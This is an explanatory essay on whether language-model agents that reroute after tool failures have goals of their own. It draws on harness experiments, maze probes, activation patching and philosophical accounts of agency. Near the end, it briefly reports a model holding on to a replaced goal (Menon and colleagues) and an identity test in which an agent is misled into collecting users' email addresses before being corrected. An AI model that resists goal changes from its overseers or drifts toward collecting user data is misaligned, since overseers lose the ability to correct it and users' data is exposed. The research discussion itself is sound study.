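The contributions won't always sum to the total gain. In the Gemma results, training added 37 points without outside help but only 14 with it, because training matters less when a list supplies the answer. One solution is the Shapley value, which averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. If we treat the two kinds of outside help as one part, training contributes about (37 + 14)/2 = 25.5 points and the help contributes about (52 + 29)/2 = 40.5, which sum to the full gain of 66.

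Li has already carried out much of this experiment for duplicate actions. Li tested 12 of the 16 possible pairings of four models with four harnesses: Codex, GitHub's Copilot CLI, Hermes and a minimal one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model to run in all four, produced duplicates in 35 to 37 percent of the relevant runs whichever harness it used. Li then used Shapley values to divide the variation that the measured factors could explain among those factors.

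| Factor | Share when a check can reveal what happened | Share when it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's rules, such as whether it accepts idempotency keys | 42% | 88% |
| Model | 39% | 2% |
| Kind of fault | 17% | 9% |
| Harness | 3% | 0% |

A harness can still make a large difference. In the same simulator, silent retries reduced the average score from 72 to 50 percent. The four harnesses evidently passed timeouts on to the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol almost never duplicated an action after a lost confirmation in any of them. Li also gave them the same instructions and restricted their tools. The harnesses were therefore alike in the ways most likely to affect duplicates, and including one that retried silently would have raised the harness's share.

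The harness may matter more for stopping than for duplicates. In SkillHorizon's long tasks, moving GPT-5.6 Sol to the Codex harness greatly reduced the number of failures in which the model submitted an answer too early.

An equivalent experiment on recovery could use ToolMaze tasks that have a second route. It would need weak and strong models, including one tested before and after recovery training. One harness would retry silently, a second would show the model each error, and a third would show each error with a list of alternatives. A program that picks valid calls at random could replace the model as a control. The faults would have to occur in the simulated service so that they also affected the harness's own retries. The log would have to record whether the harness or the model made each repeated call.

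When faults are transient and the harness retries silently, even the random program should get past the failure, because the harness makes the correction. Silent retries can't fix permanent faults. If a trained model then found the second route more often than its untrained version in the harness that only shows errors, the improvement would have to come from the weights. If the untrained version caught up once the harness listed the alternatives, a developer could get the same recovery without retraining the model.

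## Does recovering from errors show that the system has a goal of its own?

Suppose the price provider has retired its tool. The agent reads "410 Tool Permanently Removed", calls a second provider, converts $200 to €180 and sends the email. Even if the whole loop deserves credit for persisting, it is unclear whose goal it was pursuing, or whether anything inside it represented that goal. An observer could make three claims about this run.

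| Claim | What it means here | Does the reroute support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent acts as if it were trying to email the price | Yes, especially if the agent also gets past other kinds of fault |
| Representation | Something inside the agent stands for the goal and steers it to the second provider | Only partly, because a fixed rule could also switch providers |
| Ownership | The goal belongs to the agent as well as to the user who typed it | Hardly at all, because the user's goal predicts the same behaviour |

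A harness with a list of backup providers would also reroute, even if nothing in it represented the email or the colleague. So the behaviour claim can be true when the others are false.

### Acting as if there were a goal

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, calls a system minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situations and tries to maintain them despite disturbances. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Dung takes a system to aim for a state if attributing that goal to it helps us predict, understand or control what it does. A chess program qualifies, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it has no state that it keeps seeking.

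If we attribute to the agent the goal of emailing the price, we would expect it to try a second provider, look for another source of exchange rates if the converter fails, and stop once it has sent the email. If we attribute the goal of calling the price tool, we would expect it to keep calling the tool in a loop. Recovery from several different faults therefore supports the behaviour claim better than many recoveries from the same fault. ToolMaze showed that current agents often don't behave as we would expect from the goal of emailing the price, though that may partly reflect a lack of ability.

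In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through mazes drawn in text. The model saw the whole maze at every step and chose to move up, down, left or right. It made an optimal move 97 percent of the time in the smallest mazes (7 cells wide) and 79 percent in the largest (15 cells wide).

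The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the mazes, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as heading right. This is evidence of plasticity, but it doesn't test recovery, because nothing went wrong partway through a run.

In another set of mazes, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves took it toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress, as in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained that a key opens doors and stressed the need to fetch it first.

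### What can a probe read?

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to look for a representation of the goal. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. One set of probes predicted whether each cell of the maze held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Another predicted the agent's upcoming moves.

| What the probe predicted | Accuracy before the model reasoned | Accuracy after it reasoned |
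|---|---|---|
| Contents of a cell | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The probes recovered only a rough map. On average, they placed the agent and the goal less than two cells from their true positions, but they often missed walls. As the model reasoned, the probes became less accurate on the map but more accurate on the model's next move. They recovered longer plans better before the model reasoned than afterward, but even then they got the next five moves right in only 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing.

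If the agent has an inaccurate map, a wrong move may still be a sensible attempt to reach the goal. Arghal and colleagues found that 58 percent of the agent's mistakes would have been correct on the map they had decoded. But any inaccurate map makes some wrong moves look right, so this figure should be compared with a baseline, such as the share of mistakes that would have been correct on a map decoded from a different maze. Overall, the true maze also accounted for the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map did (87 percent against 82.5 percent). The researchers suggest that this is because they reduced a blurred position to a single cell.

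### Information that may go unused

Being able to read information from a system doesn't show that the system uses it. A thermostat's plastic case expands slightly as the room warms, so someone with a sensitive instrument could work out the temperature by measuring the case. But the heater responds only to the thermometer, so squeezing the case wouldn't affect the heating.

In activation patching, researchers replace some of a model's activations with those from another run. Arghal and colleagues took the replacements from mazes where they had moved the agent or the goal so that a different move was correct. Patching one layer at a time changed the model's move in none of 456 attempts, while patching all the layers together always changed it. However, replacing the activations for the maze text in every layer is close to giving the model a different maze, so this result doesn't reveal much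 about where the model represents its goal.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked more closely at the same model. In three of their cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way regardless. They also measured how far the model's moves departed from what it seemed to believe:

gap = max E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

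Here a is the move the model made, a′ stands for each of the four possible moves, and g is the value of the position a move leads to. E averages g over the positions the model might believe it is in. If the best move is worth 3 on average and the model makes one worth 2.5, the gap is 0.5.

The average gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, even though the decoded position became less precise. Reasoning may therefore have helped the model use the information it had without improving its internal map. But the researchers had to infer the values from the model's moves, and the inferred values correctly predicted new moves only 29 percent of the time before reasoning and 45 percent after it. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, so the gap before reasoning is especially hard to interpret.

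Editing the model's written reasoning had a much larger effect than editing its activations. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it every time it was less than 70 percent sure of its eventual move, and 62.5 percent of the time when it was at least 95 percent sure. Pushing the activations toward a chosen move succeeded only 3.6 percent of the time, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. Other edits to the activations might have worked, but the result is a reason to examine the text an agent writes, as well as its activations, when looking for what steers it to a second provider.

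### Changing the goal inside a model

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, provide better evidence that a representation can guide action. They gave a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, lists of two to four jobs, such as checking whether a list of words contains a palindrome. They looked for a representation of the next job in the model's attention heads, which bring information from earlier text to the point where the model is writing.

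The output of 122 heads carried that information. When the researchers transferred this output from a Python program to a C++ program, the model wrote the same operation in C++ in up to 96 percent of cases. Because the two languages need different text, the heads must have carried information about what to do, not just which words to write.

In a second experiment, the researchers used a broader set of 250 heads and changed what these heads read from the list of jobs. The model then did the next job on the substituted list about 94 percent of the time. When the researchers made the heads behave as if the model had already completed a job, it skipped that job in about 57 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent when they altered randomly chosen heads.

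Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model rereads the request, compares it with the work already in the transcript, and does what is missing, rather than carrying its goal forward from one word to the next. This resembles a thermostat comparing the room's temperature with the setting on its dial, where the request corresponds to the setting. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't mapped the whole mechanism.

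None of these jobs involved a failed tool, and models of this size don't reliably get past obstacles. So the experiments show that a representation guides ordinary work, but not that it guides recovery. An experimenter could test recovery by pausing the agent just after the 410 error and changing what the heads read, so that the request appears to be for a weather forecast. If the agent then looked for a weather service, the representation would be guiding its correction. If it were following a fixed rule to try the next price provider, it would call that provider despite the change.

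### Agency in five dimensions

Dung treats agency as a profile with five dimensions and doesn't think there is always an answer to which of two systems is more of an agent. The last column applies the dimensions to the rerouting agent.

| Dimension | What it involves | The rerouting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states despite disturbances | Meets the minimum if it recovers from varied faults |
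| Autonomy | Starting to act without outside intervention and, at a higher level, learning and developing new goals | Does nothing until the user writes |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else carrying out the action | Sends the email itself |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time | Looks for a new price before converting it |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and being able to reflect on them as reasons | Writes down reasons, which may not be what drove its choice |

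Dung judged that language models without additions lack autonomy and efficacy. Tools provide much of the missing efficacy, so a system's scores depend on its harness as well as its model. Having goals supplied by a designer doesn't disqualify a system on this account, though a system that also develops other goals scores higher on autonomy.

Dung also distinguishes habit from a more demanding kind of goal-directedness, in which a system chooses actions by the value of their expected outcomes. Psychologists test for this in animals by making a reward worthless and checking whether the animal still works for it. A researcher could test the agent similarly by telling it, when the 410 error arrives, that the colleague no longer needs the price. An agent that acts for the outcome would stop, while one with only a habit of recovering would still call the second provider.

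### A threshold for agents

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object that a scale of degrees hides an important difference. We rely on machines but trust agents, and we give agents responsibilities. They therefore want a threshold, but one that doesn't require life or consciousness.

On one account, an agent's history, possible actions and environment influence what it does, and its actions change all three. A designer may supply the agent's initial goals, but the agent must be able to form further goals from its own experience. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from other monkeys to crack food open with a stone may then try to crack open whatever else it finds.

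van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language-model systems of the time weren't yet agents, although the necessary parts existed. Coscientist, a system that ran chemistry experiments, had a repertoire but forgot each experiment when it finished. Characters in a simulated town called Smallville did have a history. They remembered conversations, drew conclusions about themselves and changed their plans when another character invited them to a party. Within the simulation, these characters fitted the model.

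A single reroute does not meet this standard. Finding a second provider is a new subgoal, but it disappears when the run ends. If the agent saved a note about the failed tool and began checking each morning which providers were working, it would come closer, because that goal would have come from its own history and not from anyone's instructions.

### What language models lack

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) sets a much stricter standard. Its example of an agent is a bacterium swimming toward sugar. The bacterium produces its own parts and the membrane around them, so it makes itself a distinct individual. Because it falls apart without food, sugar is good for it and poison is bad, whatever anyone else thinks. It also controls its exchanges with its surroundings by swimming toward the sugar and absorbing it.

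They argue that a language model fails the first two of these conditions, individuality and norms of its own, and partly fails the third, being the source of its own actions. People build and maintain it, and its training objective comes from outside. Nothing happens to our agent, for example, if it never sends the email. The model also responds to prompts instead of starting an interaction, although they accept that tools and a growing transcript make it less passive.

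*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) similarly ties agency to a lasting internal state and objectives that arise within the system, which even a Venus flytrap has. It suggests that artificial systems may need to learn through contact with the physical world to become such agents, but that this contact alone probably would not give them objectives.

Barandiaran and Almendros also argue that models don't recognise their mistakes unless prompted. The reroute looks like a counterexample, since no person told the agent that the tool had stopped working. They could reply that the 410 message was itself a prompt, and agents' poor recovery from silent failures gives some support to this reply. But agents sometimes check a booking without being told to and find that it hasn't changed, so the claim is too strong for current agents.

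The best reply for the agent is that a torpedo fails the same conditions. It doesn't build itself, and missing the ship doesn't harm it, yet it uses its errors to correct its course. The conditions therefore explain what a system needs to have a goal of its own, but they don't show that only such a system can pursue a goal.

### Is there a stable agent?

In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) question whether there is a stable enough agent to have a goal. A language model keeps no record between calls, its answers vary by chance, small changes in wording can alter them, and everything it learns about the world reaches it as text. Adding memory only gives it more text to read. Two agents can share one model, and one agent can switch between memories, so it is hard to say where an agent begins and ends.

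The agent might reroute in six of ten runs of the share task and give up in the other four. Perrier and Bennett would doubt that these runs reveal one agent with a lasting goal. They accept that people vary too, but argue that a person remains the same individual however someone describes them, whereas changing the prompt can alter an agent's basic properties.

This is a good reason not to infer from one successful run that the model has a lasting goal. The run itself could still have had a goal, because the request can stay in the transcript from the first call to the email. A torpedo operates for only a few minutes, but it can pursue a ship during that time.

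Perrier and Bennett want developers to measure this stability. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes one test. An experimenter asks an agent for its main directive about user data, gives it a misleading instruction to collect users' email addresses, and then applies a weak or strong correction. The score depends on how far the agent's stated directive returns to the original. Since the experimenter supplies the correction, a good score shows that the agent can recover when corrected, but not that it would recover by itself.

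### Does an assigned goal count?

Rosenblueth and colleagues held that a torpedo's purpose is intrinsic even though its crew chooses the target, because the signal that guides it works the same way whoever chose the target. By that standard, a language-model agent can still have an intrinsic purpose if someone typed its goal into a prompt.

People also pursue goals that others assign. A clerk whose manager asks for the share price may look for a second source, just as the agent did. Unlike the agent, the clerk has reasons to accept the task, such as keeping a job or helping a colleague, and could refuse it for other reasons. Barandiaran and Almendros trace these reasons to a network of interests and habits through which people maintain their identity. The reroute is not evidence that the agent has such a network.

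Resisting a new instruction does not necessarily show that an agent has a goal of its own. When Menon and colleagues replaced Qwen3-235B's goal, the model held on to the old one because it was following the pattern of its earlier actions. Conversely, an agent that drops a task when the user cancels it may be following a more general goal of doing what the user wants.

### Could imitation explain the reroute?

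Training text contains many examples of people trying another website when one is down. A model that continues such text might call a second provider without representing the goal. Barandiaran and Almendros describe the behaviour of language models as "purpose-structured", meaning it has the form of purposeful action because people with purposes wrote the training text. Dung similarly thinks that the most useful goal to attribute to a sufficiently complex model before further training is predicting text accurately.

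When an agent reroutes once after a familiar error, imitation explains the behavior as well as a represented goal does. A task where the usual response is wrong can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the user asks the agent to call the price tool once a minute and report when it starts working again, and the tool returns the familiar 503 error. An agent that copies the usual steps will switch to another provider, while one that works from the request will keep calling the tool.

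Existing results are mixed. When an agent is drawn to the useless key, a learned association seems to be overriding the task. But the coding model carried out the same operation in a different programming language, which copying a sequence of words can't explain.

The training text also includes examples of people monitoring broken services, so the model may be imitating them. But a model that responds correctly across many unfamiliar combinations of goals and faults has to keep track of what the user wants. Imitation then explains how the model acquired this ability, as it does for the capuchin, and is compatible with the model representing a goal.

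Evidence that an agent has a goal of its own would have to come from a different kind of experiment, one that gives agents many unrelated assignments and checks whether they keep seeking a state that none of the assignments calls for. A small first test could use the key. The experimenter would remove every mention of keys from the prompt and place walls between the agent and the key. If the agent went around the walls from different starting points, it would be persisting toward something that no user had assigned. Barandiaran and Almendros would still deny that the goal was the agent's own, because failing to reach the key would not harm the agent.
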